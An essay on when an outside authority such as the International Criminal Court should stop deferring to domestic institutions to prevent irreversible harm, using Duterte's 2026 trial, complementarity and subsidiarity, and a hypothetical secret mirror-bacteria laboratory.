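# When an Outside Authority Should Stop Waiting: Deference to Domestic Institutions and the Prevention of Irreversible Harm

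## What it means to defer to domestic institutions, and why irreversible harm is the hard case

An outside authority is a body that has the power to act inside a self-governing community and a duty to hold back by default. It may be a court, a council of states or a higher level of government. It defers when it could act but leaves the matter to domestic institutions, meaning the community's own courts, legislature, police and regulators. Some outside authorities, such as the International Criminal Court, promise to step in only after those institutions have failed. How well this approach works depends on the kind of harm.

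Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, went on trial at the International Criminal Court on 30 November 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of crimes against humanity over killings between November 2011 and March 2019 in a crackdown on drug users and sellers, and he pleaded not guilty, according to AFP's *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026). The Philippines had asked the Court to leave the matter to Philippine investigators, but the judges reviewed their work, were not satisfied, and let the prosecutor continue. Duterte could still be tried more than seven years after the last of the alleged killings.

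Now suppose a laboratory in another country is secretly building a mirror bacterium, a living cell whose molecules are mirror images of the ones that all known life uses. The country's regulators either do not know or do not mind. An informant has told a foreign government that the work is a few months from completion. If the cell escapes and spreads, nobody will be able to eradicate it.

The laboratory is invented, but scientists do fear mirror bacteria. According to the World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators. That could expose much multicellular life to deadly infection and let the bacteria colonize some environments like an invasive species, perhaps disrupting ecosystems irreversibly. BBC Science Focus reports that some experts worry a rogue state, a bioterrorist or merely a curious scientist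 could make such a cell before long. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make one was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the parts.

Duterte's trial is an ex post response, meaning one that follows the harm, as punishment and compensation do. Stopping the laboratory would be ex ante prevention, meaning action taken before the harm because it is forecast. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), an American policy institute, favour prevention in the laboratory's field. They recommend an international code of conduct, and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, against creating any mirror bacteria. Such commitments bind only the people who make them, and a laboratory that hides its work is unlikely to make one.

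Irreversible harm is harm that no later action can undo or adequately compensate, and both cases involve it. The charges against Duterte list 84 murders, which prosecutors describe as a sample. Estimates of the deaths during his presidential term range from the national police's figure of more than 6,000 to the 30,000 that some human rights groups claim, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026). A verdict cannot undo these deaths, so deference looks acceptable here only because the Court's job is to punish, and waiting did not remove the chance to do so. If its job had been to save the victims, waiting would have been disastrous in the Philippines too.

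The point of no return is the last moment at which action can still prevent the harm, and it can come well before anyone gets hurt. In a laboratory, it might be the day a living cell leaves the building or the day somebody posts the instructions for making it. Bostrom's *Existential risks* (2002), an early philosophical survey of dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, describes Australian researchers who tried to design a contraceptive virus for mice and instead produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work in the open literature. Once such a result is published, an authority that raids the laboratory is too late to contain it, even if nobody has yet fallen ill.

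### Two rules of deference

Complementarity is the International Criminal Court's rule that it takes a case only if no state is genuinely dealing with it. The International Law Association's *Complementarity in International Criminal Law* (2022) explains it as a rule of priority. Domestic courts and the international court both have jurisdiction over the same crimes, and under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the Court, the domestic courts go first. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and for Rwanda followed the opposite rule, primacy, which gave the international judges the stronger claim.

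The Philippine case shows how long complementarity can take to apply. The government's request for deferral reached the judges in November 2021, two months after they had authorised an investigation. According to the International Criminal Court's *Situation in the Republic of the Philippines* (2023), the prosecutor asked to resume in June 2022, the pre-trial judges agreed in January 2023, and a majority of the appeals judges confirmed the decision that July. Settling the state's claim that it was handling the matter itself therefore took about twenty months, including the appeal, which is a tolerable delay for a murder trial.

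Under the broader principle of subsidiarity, a higher authority acts only where a lower one cannot do the job adequately. The principle underlies federal states, and the European Union has written it into its treaties. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, the Union may act in fields it shares with its member states only if they cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves and the Union can do it better because of the action's scale or effects.

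Subsidiarity leaves room for prevention while complementarity leaves almost none, and this difference matters a good deal when harm is irreversible. Judges who apply complementarity look at what a state has done, or is doing, about a crime that has already happened. Legislators who apply subsidiarity estimate what states could do about a problem, and they can make that estimate before any damage occurs.

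But a rule that lets the higher level act on its own forecast may restrain it very little, because such estimates are hard to check. A 2021 working paper for the European Parliament found that the Union's Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. National parliaments can object to a draft law within eight weeks, and three times enough of them have objected to force a formal review. The European Commission, which had proposed the laws, kept two of the three proposals and withdrew the other while denying any breach.

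### Why an outsider should wait

The most practical reason to defer is local knowledge. Local police and regulators can read the files, know which officials to believe and will live with the result. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026), a study of whether a superintelligent machine could legitimately hold political authority, takes from the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal the idea that authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. Rost adds, from the literature on dispersed government, that many separate authorities can experiment and make up for each other's mistakes, which a single higher authority cannot do. This reason is weaker in the mirror-bacteria case, because local knowledge helps only if the people who have it are looking, and a foreign biologist may understand the organism better than the local inspector does.

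Consent gives a different kind of reason to defer, because an authority that depends on its members' agreement has to take their resentment seriously. The Security Council could impose the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, but states had to choose to join the International Criminal Court. The International Law Association recounts that they were wary of a permanent court with an independent prosecutor and no predictable list of defendants. Putting domestic courts first helped to persuade them. The preamble to the treaty, in the text published by the International Criminal Court (2021), also assures states that nothing in the treaty authorises a state to intervene in another's internal affairs. States can also withdraw their consent. The Philippines left the Court in 2019, after the Court had opened a preliminary inquiry into the drug killings. The Court has gone on to try Duterte for acts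 before the withdrawal, but two of the five appeals judges in 2023 thought it had lost the power to proceed.

Self-government is also valuable in itself. In the second part of his account of subsidiarity, Follesdal holds that people have a claim to run the affairs that mainly concern them, even where an outsider would do it better. John Stuart Mill and Michael Walzer developed this idea into a case against most foreign intervention. Rost pairs it with the philosopher David Estlund's argument that it is a fallacy to conclude that someone may command because they know more. A doctor who is right about a patient's diet still has no right to impose it. The argument is strongest when the harm from a bad choice stays within the country. A mirror bacterium would spread across the border to neighbours who also have a claim to govern themselves.

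An outside authority may also raise a false alarm, by intervening against a project that would have done no serious harm or that domestic institutions would have stopped in time. Before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as a real risk at the time, because people can act only on the knowledge they have. On that view, an authority that stopped the test for this reason would have acted reasonably, though its alarm about the atmosphere would have been false. False alarms are hard to recognise afterwards, because once the authority has closed a laboratory, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed open.

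### Why waiting can fail

Domestic failure is harder to identify before the harm occurs, however. When a murder goes unpunished for years, the police and courts have visibly failed. A regulator's silence about an unfinished project is much weaker evidence of failure. The regulator may not know about the work, may have inspected it and found it safe, or may be protecting it on orders from above. An outside authority often cannot tell which is true until the organism is released.

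Bostrom argues that the usual method of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is "unworkable" for dangers that could end human history, and that respect for sovereignty does not excuse inaction. He wants states to stay ready to act pre-emptively as a last resort, after persuasion has failed and with no more force than the danger requires. He rules out waiting for a visible demonstration of the danger because the demonstration "might itself be the end".

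The argument is hard to fault in Bostrom's example, where anyone can predict that a self-replicating machine will soon reach people who would use it to kill, and that no defence will be ready. Few people would insist on waiting in that case. The government with the informant's report is far less certain. It does not know whether the cell would survive outside the laboratory, whether the informant is honest, or whether a local inspector is due next week. Bostrom's example shows that deference must have a limit, but not how anyone would know they had reached it.

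A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Let F be the date on which the outside authority can prove that domestic institutions have failed, let d be the time it then needs to act effectively, and let T be the point of no return. A rule of waiting for proof succeeds when

F + d < T.

In the Duterte case, the aim was to preserve the chance of a trial, so T was the day the defendant would die or become unfit, or the witnesses would be gone. The pre-trial judges rejected the Philippines' claim in January 2023 (F), and the trial opened almost four years later (d). The defendant is now 81, and his lawyers say he is too frail to take a full part in his defence, though an independent panel found him fit. The inequality held, but nobody could have known the margin in advance.

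With the hidden laboratory, proof of failure may arrive only with the escape, so that F is no earlier than T. The rule then fails however small d is. Faster inspectors and a standing force would shorten d, but the problem is that F comes too late. If a government instead funds the work openly and turns inspectors away, that is some proof of failure while there is still time to act, and the ordinary rule can handle it. The hard cases are those where the project is secret, or where the domestic regulator's good faith is in real doubt until the end.

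When the threatened harm is irreversible, an outside authority that waits for proof will act too late if the danger is real and domestic institutions were not going to stop it. But if it acts on a forecast, it will sometimes stop a project that was harmless or that domestic institutions had under control, and the community may never fully recover the self-government it lost.

The second loss, of self-government, can be lasting because the power to intervene again tends to remain even after the damage from one intervention has been repaired. A government can reopen a laboratory and pay damages, and Bostrom even suggests compensating the people of a country that has suffered a pre-emptive strike. Emergency powers are harder to undo. Rost contrasts the Roman dictator Cincinnatus, who took emergency command in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned, with the twentieth century,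 when emergency powers repeatedly outgrew the emergencies that had justified them. The legal mechanisms for handing over such power have usually been stronger than those for getting it back. A community can therefore survive a single mistaken raid, but a standing licence to raid on suspicion changes its constitution. Loss of life is still worse because it is irreversible, whereas people who have lost some of their self-government can struggle to regain it.

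### Where the question arises, and what a rule must settle

Deference is easiest in international criminal justice, because courts mainly act after the crime, although the Rome Statute is also meant to help prevent new crimes by ending impunity. Deference is harder when the aim is to protect people from mass atrocity, because foreign governments must decide whether to act while a state is killing its own people or failing to protect them. The first massacres are evidence of that failure, but they are also part of the harm. In arms control, a state may finish building a weapon after others first suspect it but before they can prove it. Federations face the problem whenever a province tolerates a danger that will spread beyond its borders.

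The same question has come up in writing about AI. Some proposals, such as the Gatekeeper scenario, describe a superintelligent system that guards against certain dangers and otherwise leaves human communities alone. Rost tests a stricter version of the idea without endorsing it. The system would have authority only over a specified domain, such as monitoring risks to human survival, and national and local institutions would keep authority over everything else. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve the system's role, and its mandate would lapse unless they renewed it at set intervals. This division of authority settles which matters belong to the system, but not how long it must wait when it is unclear whether a human regulator is about to deal with one of them.

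Anyone who writes a rule for an outside authority, of whatever kind, has to make five choices:

1. The test of failure: what domestic institutions must have done, or left undone, before the authority may treat them as having failed.
2. The harms covered: which dangers are grave and irreversible enough that the authority need not wait for that test.
3. The threshold: how much evidence of danger, and of likely domestic failure, the authority must show before it acts early.
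4. The grace period: how long domestic institutions get to deal with a danger after they have been told of it, and what happens when the point of no return may come sooner.
5. The steps and the decision-maker: which measures come first, when the authority may skip to harsher ones, and who decides that the conditions for each have been met.

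## Testing whether domestic institutions have failed

The International Criminal Court has a more detailed test of domestic failure than most outside authorities have, so anyone drafting a new rule is likely to start from it. The test is set out in three articles of the Rome Statute. Article 17 defines when the Court must leave a case to a state, Article 18 covers the first exchange between the prosecutor and the states concerned, and Article 19 covers later disputes about a particular case.

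### How the judges decide

Under Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the judges of the International Criminal Court first ask whether a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting the case, or has investigated it and decided not to prosecute. If no state has done either, the Court can take the case, provided it is grave enough. If a state has acted, the Court must stay out unless that state is unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely.

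The judges look for three signs of unwillingness:

- The state is using the proceedings to shield the suspect from criminal responsibility.
- It has delayed without justification, in a way that does not fit an intent to bring the suspect to justice.
- Its investigators or courts lack independence or impartiality, and are handling the case in a way that does not fit that intent.

Inability means that a state cannot obtain the accused or the evidence, or cannot otherwise carry out its proceedings, because its national judicial system has wholly or substantially collapsed or is unavailable.

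*The principle of complementarity in practice*, a paper twelve specialists wrote for the International Criminal Court's first prosecutor in 2003, explains that the word "genuinely" was a compromise. Several governments had refused to accept "effectively" because they feared the Court would hold their legal systems to a perfectionist standard. A slow or clumsy prosecution can therefore still be genuine. The specialists also advised the prosecutor to judge the process rather than the verdict, so acquitting an apparently guilty person would not in itself prove unwillingness.

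They expected unwillingness to be harder to prove than inability, because it requires inferring hidden motives and accusing a government of bad faith. Governments are also divided. If the army blocks honest investigators, the unwillingness of one branch makes another unable to investigate.

Article 18 applies when a member state refers a situation to the Court or the prosecutor takes it up independently. The prosecutor must notify all member states, and any other state that would normally deal with the crimes. A state then has one month to reply that it is investigating the acts or has already done so. If it asks the prosecutor to defer, the prosecutor must, unless the pre-trial judges authorise the investigation anyway. The prosecutor can review a deferral after six months, or earlier if the state's willingness or ability changes significantly, and can ask for progress reports in the meantime.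 In the Philippine case, the prosecutor deferred, then asked to resume the investigation about seven months after the government's request.

Under Article 19 of the Rome Statute, a suspect or a state can challenge the International Criminal Court's right to hear a case, normally only once and no later than the start of the trial. If a state brings the challenge, the prosecutor must suspend the investigation until the judges rule, but warrants already issued stay valid. If the judges decide not to hear the case, the prosecutor can ask them to reconsider when new facts undermine their reasons.

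### When doing nothing is enough

The Court can also act when a state is doing nothing, a case that the common summary "unwilling or unable" leaves out. Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, faced charges over an attack on the village of Bogoro in February 2003. He argued that the Court could not try him unless it first found Congo unwilling or unable to do so. Congo had closed its own proceedings in October 2007 to hand him over, and its government confirmed that nobody there was investigating him. The appeals judges rejected his argument in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the Appeal of Mr. Germain Katanga against the Oral Decision* (2009), holding that a state's willingness and ability do not matter when it is taking no action.

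The judges relied first on the wording of Article 17, which applies the tests of unwillingness and inability to an investigation or prosecution that a state has actually undertaken. They added that Katanga's reading would defeat the Statute's purpose of ending impunity, because a state could keep the Court out for ever by being capable of a prosecution that it had no intention of bringing. Katanga also argued that states would neglect their duty to prosecute if they could pass cases to The Hague. The judges replied that the Court cannot order a state to open an investigation, and that it was "purely speculative" to suppose that a state would open one just because the Court had turned the case down.

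The ruling left open how closely a domestic case must match the Court's own. In 2014, the appeals judges in the case of Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the former Libyan ruler, required a domestic investigation to cover the same person and substantially the same conduct. They look at how far the incidents in the two investigations overlap. Critics object that this makes states investigate whichever incidents the prosecutor chose. A government with few investigators might have a sound case against a warlord over one massacre and still count as inactive because the prosecutor had picked another.

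Inaction works as a test for the Court because the crime is usually known. The test would also have advantages for other outside authorities, since inaction is fairly easy to observe and they could apply the test without accusing anyone of bad faith. But a regulator that does nothing about a hidden laboratory may not know the laboratory exists.

Giving notice can partly fix this. The International Criminal Court's specialists thought that if the prosecutor had notified every relevant state and none had replied, the silence should count as initial evidence that no domestic case existed. Similarly, a regulator's silence is much stronger evidence once someone has told it where the laboratory is. But a notice can also reach the people running the project. The Statute therefore lets the prosecutor notify states in confidence and withhold details where necessary to protect people, preserve evidence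 or keep suspects from fleeing. An authority trying to prevent a catastrophe would need at least as much discretion, because a sponsor who learns of the suspicion may speed up the work or move it.

### Why the test suits punishment

A crime that is over will not get worse while lawyers argue about who should try it, and the Statute sets no time limit on prosecuting the crimes it covers. Evidence does decay, but some of it, such as what a politician told an interviewer, can still be useful to a court many years later. *Duterte defense tells International Criminal Court drug war killings aren't crimes against humanity* (Corder, 2026) reports that the first witness against Duterte was the journalist Maria Ressa, and that prosecutors expected her to testify about interviews she had conducted with him.

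Mistakes about deference are also easier to correct when the aim is a trial. If the prosecutor defers to a state that then does nothing, the prosecutor can reconsider at the six-month review. Some suspects and witnesses will have died by then, and the mistake is permanent for victims whose cases depended on them. Usually, though, trusting the wrong government only delays the trial. An authority that trusts the wrong government about a mirror bacterium has no later chance to correct the mistake.

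The Court does make some forecasts. *Complementarity* (Rastan, 2010) describes the assessment before an investigation opens as "predictive", because there are no identified suspects or specific charges yet. When the judges authorised an investigation in Kenya in 2010, they considered which groups of people and incidents it was likely to focus on, and whether Kenya was dealing with those. So international judges can apply a test of domestic failure to cases that do not exist yet. But in the Kenya decision they were predicting what a prosecutor would do about crimes that had already taken place, which is much easier than predicting whether an unfinished organism will escape.

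### What the Court can do while it waits

The Statute allows some urgent steps before the question of deference is settled. Under Article 18(6), the prosecutor can, in exceptional cases, ask the judges for permission to preserve evidence even while a state has charge of the case. The prosecutor must show a unique opportunity to obtain important evidence or a significant risk that it will not be available later. During a challenge under Article 19, the prosecutor can also seek authority to finish taking a witness's testimony, or to work with states to stop a suspect from absconding if the prosecutor has already requested a warrant.

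The powers in Article 18(6) protect the trial rather than potential victims. During a deferral, the Court can arrange to record the testimony of a dying witness to a massacre, but the prosecutor cannot use these powers against people planning another massacre, even if the same witness warns of it.

Article 58 goes further by allowing the judges to order an arrest where it appears necessary to prevent a person from continuing to commit a crime, or from committing a related crime that arises out of the same circumstances. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person has already committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction. An attempt can qualify, but only after the person has taken a substantial step towards committing the crime. The power therefore suits a commander partway through a campaign of killing. It would not cover a scientist whose work is dangerous but is not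 an international crime. The Court also has no police of its own to make the arrest.

Other courts can order a state to keep a situation unchanged while they consider the case, which comes closer to prevention. A drafter can take from the Rome Statute the principle of separating temporary protection from the final decision about who should act. This principle becomes harder to apply as the temporary measure becomes more intrusive. Preserving a document burdens a state little, whereas closing a laboratory for a year may end the project.

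### How long the test takes

The table compares the dates of the alleged crimes with those of the proceedings in the Katanga case and two ongoing cases. Osama Elmasry Njeem allegedly ran prisons in Tripoli, Libya, that held thousands of people for long periods. The judges suspect him of crimes including murder, torture and rape at Mitiga Prison.

| | Katanga (Congo) | Duterte (Philippines) | Njeem (Libya) |
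|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged crimes | February 2003 | November 2011 to March 2019 | From February 2015 |
| Arrest warrant | July 2007 | March 2025 | January 2025 |
| Request to leave the case or investigation to the state | February 2009 | November 2021 | April 2026 |
| Final ruling on that request | September 2009 | July 2023 | None yet |
| Trial opened | November 2009 | November 2026 | Not in custody |

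On 2 November 2026 the judges found that they had jurisdiction over Njeem but postponed deciding whether the case was admissible (International Criminal Court, 2026). They gave him until 29 January 2027 to submit more material, including updates on the proceedings said to be under way in Libya, and again invited Libya to respond. By that deadline, nearly twelve years will have passed since the earliest alleged crimes, and nine months since the challenge reached the judges. The extra time is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether Libya is really prosecuting him, but it would be hard to defend if prisoners' lives depended on the answer.

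In the Duterte case, International Criminal Court (ICC) judges had ruled that the Philippine inquiries did not match the Court's investigation closely enough to justify a deferral. On the second day of the trial, Duterte's lawyer Peter Haynes still argued that the case belonged in the Philippines, according to AFP's *Duterte defence says ICC should not hear crimes against humanity case* (2026). He told the judges that the Court had "supplanted" Philippine jurisdiction instead of complementing it, according to CNA's *Duterte's lawyer tells ICC his case should be tossed out* (2026).

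Haynes also argued that the killings were ordinary murders rather than crimes against humanity, which must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Corder reports his claim that no court in The Hague has ever convicted anyone of such crimes without an armed conflict in the background. If the judges accept that these were ordinary murders, the Court has no jurisdiction over them, however badly the Philippine courts have performed. If the judges reject it, his argument for Philippine jurisdiction comes late, because under Article 19, once a trial begins, a defendant can normally contest admissibility only on the ground that another court has already tried him for the same conduct.

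Most of the delay in these cases had other causes. Katanga's challenge took seven and a half months, including the appeal, out of more than six years between the attack and his trial. The Philippine dispute took about twenty months out of fifteen years. Deciding to investigate, gathering evidence and getting hold of the suspect took up the rest. A preventive authority could avoid some of that, because it does not have to prove anyone's guilt. But the laboratory in the earlier example was only a few months from finishing, so even a dispute as short as Katanga's, the shortest of those that have ended, might have lasted too long.

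### Can later punishment prevent earlier harm?

Defenders of complementarity can reply that it prevents crimes indirectly. Governments that expect the Court to step in have a reason to prosecute crimes themselves, and commanders who expect someone to prosecute have a reason not to kill. Luis Moreno-Ocampo, the Court's first prosecutor, said in 2003 that a lack of trials in The Hague would be a major success if it resulted from working national institutions.

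Lawyers use the term "positive complementarity" for a policy of encouraging and helping states to bring their own cases. The International Criminal Court's specialists suggested that the prosecutor could remind governments of their duties, share evidence and give technical advice. They thought the Court's inquiries would often be enough to encourage genuine proceedings. They also warned against getting too close to a national investigation, because a prosecutor who has advised on it will find it awkward to denounce it later as a sham.

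Colombia is the best-known example. The prosecutor's office kept the country under preliminary examination, the stage before a formal investigation, from 2004 to 2021. During those years, Colombian courts convicted soldiers who had murdered civilians and passed them off as guerrillas killed in combat, and the 2016 peace agreement created a special tribunal for crimes committed in the war. It is hard to say how much the Court contributed to this, since victims' groups and many Colombian judges were pressing for the same thing.

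The Court's influence is easier to see in Guinea. Security forces killed more than 150 people at an opposition rally in a Conakry stadium on 28 September 2009. The prosecutor's office opened a preliminary examination the next month and kept up the pressure. A Guinean court began the trial in September 2022, thirteen years after the massacre, and in July 2024 it convicted Moussa Dadis Camara, the military ruler at the time of the killings, of crimes against humanity. Mamady Doumbouya, who had seized power in 2021, pardoned him in 2025. The Court's pressure had led to a domestic trial, but the Court could not make the government uphold the sentence.

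The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons looked for the second effect in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016). They compared countries over time, using counts of intentional killings of civilians by governments and rebel groups. They asked whether the killing fell where a state had joined the Court, the Court had begun to act, or the state had written international crimes into its own law. They concluded that the Court can deter some governments, and those rebel groups that want to be seen as legitimate, while groups that do not care about legitimacy have less to lose.

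This is evidence that punishment can save lives, but states choose whether to join the Court, and a government that already intends to kill fewer people may be more willing to join. That makes it hard to separate the Court's effect from the government's intention. The finding is also an average, so an authority can infer little from it about any one government. In the Philippines, the Court's preliminary examination began in February 2018, yet the charges against Duterte cover alleged killings up to March 2019, when the country's withdrawal from the Court took effect.

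Deterrence also depends on what the dangerous person believes. A commander who orders a massacre knows that people will die and can weigh that against the risk of prison. But a biologist who thinks a mirror cell is harmless does not expect to commit a crime, and someone who hopes to destroy humanity does not expect to face trial. The threat of later prosecution therefore adds little protection against projects like these, although a law against starting the work could deter the biologist.

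### Asking whether institutions will fail in time

To apply a preventive test, an authority has to predict whether domestic institutions will stop a project before the point of no return. Complementarity, by contrast, concerns crimes already committed, and even "manifestly failing", the phrase used in the responsibility to protect populations from mass atrocity, describes a failure already under way.

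The notation from the previous section can express the change. T is the point of no return, and d is the time the outside authority needs to act effectively. Let S be the date on which domestic institutions would stop the project if the outside authority left them to it, with S infinite if they never would. Domestic institutions fail in the sense that matters when

S ≥ T,

and the authority has to estimate how likely that is before T − d, while it still has time to act.

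Suppose the laboratory will finish in 120 days and foreign inspectors would need 30 days to organise an effective intervention, so they must decide by day 90. The domestic regulator is honest and competent, but the law gives it 60 days to arrange an inspection and gives the laboratory another 75 days to contest a closure order. The regulator will close the laboratory on day 135, 15 days too late. Nobody has shielded anyone, the delay has a lawful justification and the courts are working normally. Under Article 17 this country would look neither unwilling nor unable, yet its institutions will fail to prevent the harm.

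The remedy in such a case might be modest. If the legislature passes an emergency law or a judge shortens the hearing, the regulator can finish in time without foreign inspectors. An outside authority that identifies why it expects the regulator to fail can ask for that change, which respects self-government more than taking over the case.

Four signs are visible before any harm occurs.

**Legal power to stop the project.** Someone in the country must have the legal power to halt the work before it causes damage. A regulator whose powers cover only a list of known pathogens may have no authority over an organism that does not exist yet. This sign is the easiest to check because statutes are usually public, and an outside authority can point to a gap in them without accusing anyone of bad faith. Such a gap is strong evidence that domestic institutions will fail, unless the legislature can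 close it in time.

**Access to information.** A regulator cannot stop work it does not know about, so it matters whether laboratories must report dangerous experiments and whether inspectors can enter without permission. The outside authority also needs to be able to see what the regulator is doing. The International Criminal Court's specialists recommended drawing an adverse inference when a state refuses to admit trial monitors. That inference is weaker when a state refuses access to a laboratory, which may have honest reasons to keep foreigners away from trade secrets or dangerous organisms. It becomes stronger if the state also refuses an inspector from a neutral country who has promised secrecy.

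The outside authority should check whether domestic institutions are independent of the project's sponsors. If the army both funds a laboratory and appoints its regulator, the regulator's approval gives little assurance. The authority should ask who can dismiss the inspectors, who controls their budget, and whether a court can overrule a minister who protects the work. It should assess each branch of government separately, because an independent court may be able to stop a project that the executive sponsors.

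A regulator that has closed a powerful sponsor's laboratory before is more likely to do it again, and one that has repeatedly ignored warnings deserves less trust. Past conduct can mislead, however, because nobody has yet had to stop a mirror bacterium, and a regulator that handles ordinary accidents well may not recognise a new kind of danger. A country may also have replaced its government or inspectors since the last failure.

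Domestic institutions can stop a project in time only if they have the power to do so, learn of the danger and are willing to act, so strength in one of these cannot offset a serious weakness in another. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90 per cent chance that the law is adequate, a 70 per cent chance that the regulator will then learn of the danger in time, and an 80 per cent chance that it will then act promptly. The chance that it stops the project is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50 per cent. An institution that looks fairly good on all three counts may therefore still fail about half the time. Past conduct helps the authority estimate each of these chances, so the authority should not count it again as a separate reason for trust or suspicion.

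An outside authority could check most of this before it suspects any particular project, which would save time in an emergency. Governments may resist such checks. According to the International Criminal Court's specialists, one of the main fears of some states during the Rome Statute negotiations was that their entire legal systems would be scrutinized. A preventive authority can limit the intrusion by examining only the institutions that would have to stop a specified kind of project, such as the regulator, the court that hears the regulator's applications and the officials who control the regulator's budget.

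## Deciding which harms cannot wait for that test

Most failures of domestic institutions cause damage that somebody can later repair or pay for, and an outside authority can leave those failures to the ordinary test. Whoever drafts the rule has to specify which harms cannot wait. The word "irreversible" is too imprecise on its own, because it has several meanings, and in the loosest sense everything people do is irreversible.

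### What counts as irreversible

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, examines the word "irreversible" in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) and *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). He observes that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A rule for outside authorities therefore needs a narrower definition of the word.

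Some harm, such as death, is physically permanent. Other harm is reversible in principle but costs too much to undo. Australians released cane toads in 1935 to eat the beetles in their sugar cane, and there are now so many toads that catching them all, though possible in theory, would cost too much. This second kind of irreversibility is a matter of degree, and a new technique can reduce it. Economists who calculate when it is worth waiting for more information usually mean this kind.

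There are also losses that money cannot replace. In 2012, Islamist fighters destroyed the mausoleums of Muslim saints in Timbuktu, Mali. Masons had rebuilt them by 2015, yet in 2017 judges at the International Criminal Court awarded 2.7 million euros in reparations, partly for the townspeople's distress. The money acknowledged the loss, but neither it nor the rebuilding restored what the fighters had destroyed. Sunstein stresses that such a loss can differ in kind from a loss of money without being infinitely bad. For example, people accept a small risk of death every time they drive to see a friend.

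An outside authority should act early only against a harm that is large, that is impossible or prohibitively expensive to undo, and that trials, payments or repairs would do little to remedy. A banking collapse can ruin millions of people, but a government can refund their deposits. If a town demolishes its medieval chapel, the loss is permanent, but it falls mostly on the community whose institutions allowed it. The escape of a mirror bacterium could meet all three conditions.

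The more drastic the intervention, the larger the threatened harm must be to justify it. A court may keep one man off an aeroplane for a week if it fears harm only to him, but a council should fear harm to a great many people before it sends soldiers into a laboratory.

### The precautionary principle

Governments often cite the precautionary principle to justify acting before they have proof. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The declaration's version of the principle leaves open what a government should do. The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and activists in 1998, went further. It called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it put the burden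 of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a government cannot follow the stronger version of the precautionary principle, because it forbids both action and inaction. A regulator that requires years of tests before approving a drug protects patients from unsafe drugs, but some people will die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. People who think the principle gives clear advice usually consider only one of the risks.

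The objection applies fully to intervention in another community. Chemists study mirror-image molecules, which are not alive, because the body breaks them down slowly and they might make long-lasting medicines. An outside authority that mistook this work for an attempt to build a mirror cell could delay a treatment, and the deaths of patients in the meantime would be as irreversible as deaths from an escaped mirror cell. A raid can also kill people or start a war.

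Defenders of the precautionary principle have answered its critics by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would let people choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only under conditions he adapts from John Rawls. They must lack reliable probabilities for the outcomes and care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must also carry a realistic threat of outcomes they could not accept.

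A ban on making mirror bacteria fits these conditions quite well. Nobody knows how likely a disaster is, scientists take the danger seriously, and most of the hoped-for medical benefits would come from mirror molecules, which do not require a living mirror cell. The conditions give much weaker support to a ban on a general technology such as gene editing, because patients care a great deal about its benefits.

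Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers the charge of paralysis more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). His consistency requirement is that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is enough to justify closing a laboratory, the same chance that the closure will cause a catastrophe counts equally against it. A temporary stop order would normally meet this requirement, but a missile strike on a laboratory in a nuclear-armed state probably would not.

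Sunstein himself accepts a narrow precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, and says that regulators should consider the costs of precaution and any catastrophe it might cause. This narrows the dispute, since nearly everyone in it would let a government act against some terrible dangers without proof, provided that it examines its remedy as carefully as the threat.

### Bostrom's case for standing prevention

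All these principles assume that somebody has noticed a particular danger. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the strongest case for a permanent system of prevention that would look for dangers everywhere. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

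Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A few murderous people in each country would have been enough to destroy its cities. A real bomb needs uranium or plutonium that is very hard to make, but scientists had no control over that.

He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause mass destruction even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more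 than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Deference is a problem here because the weakest regulator sets the risk for everyone. Suppose that each of 190 states has a 99 per cent chance of stopping every such project on its territory in a given year, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99 to the power of 190, or about 15 per cent. Even if every state could pass a test of its domestic institutions, the world would probably suffer a disaster within the year.

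Bostrom considers limiting dangerous research and changing people's motives, but he thinks general protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme version, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious activity, and officers respond to whatever it flags.

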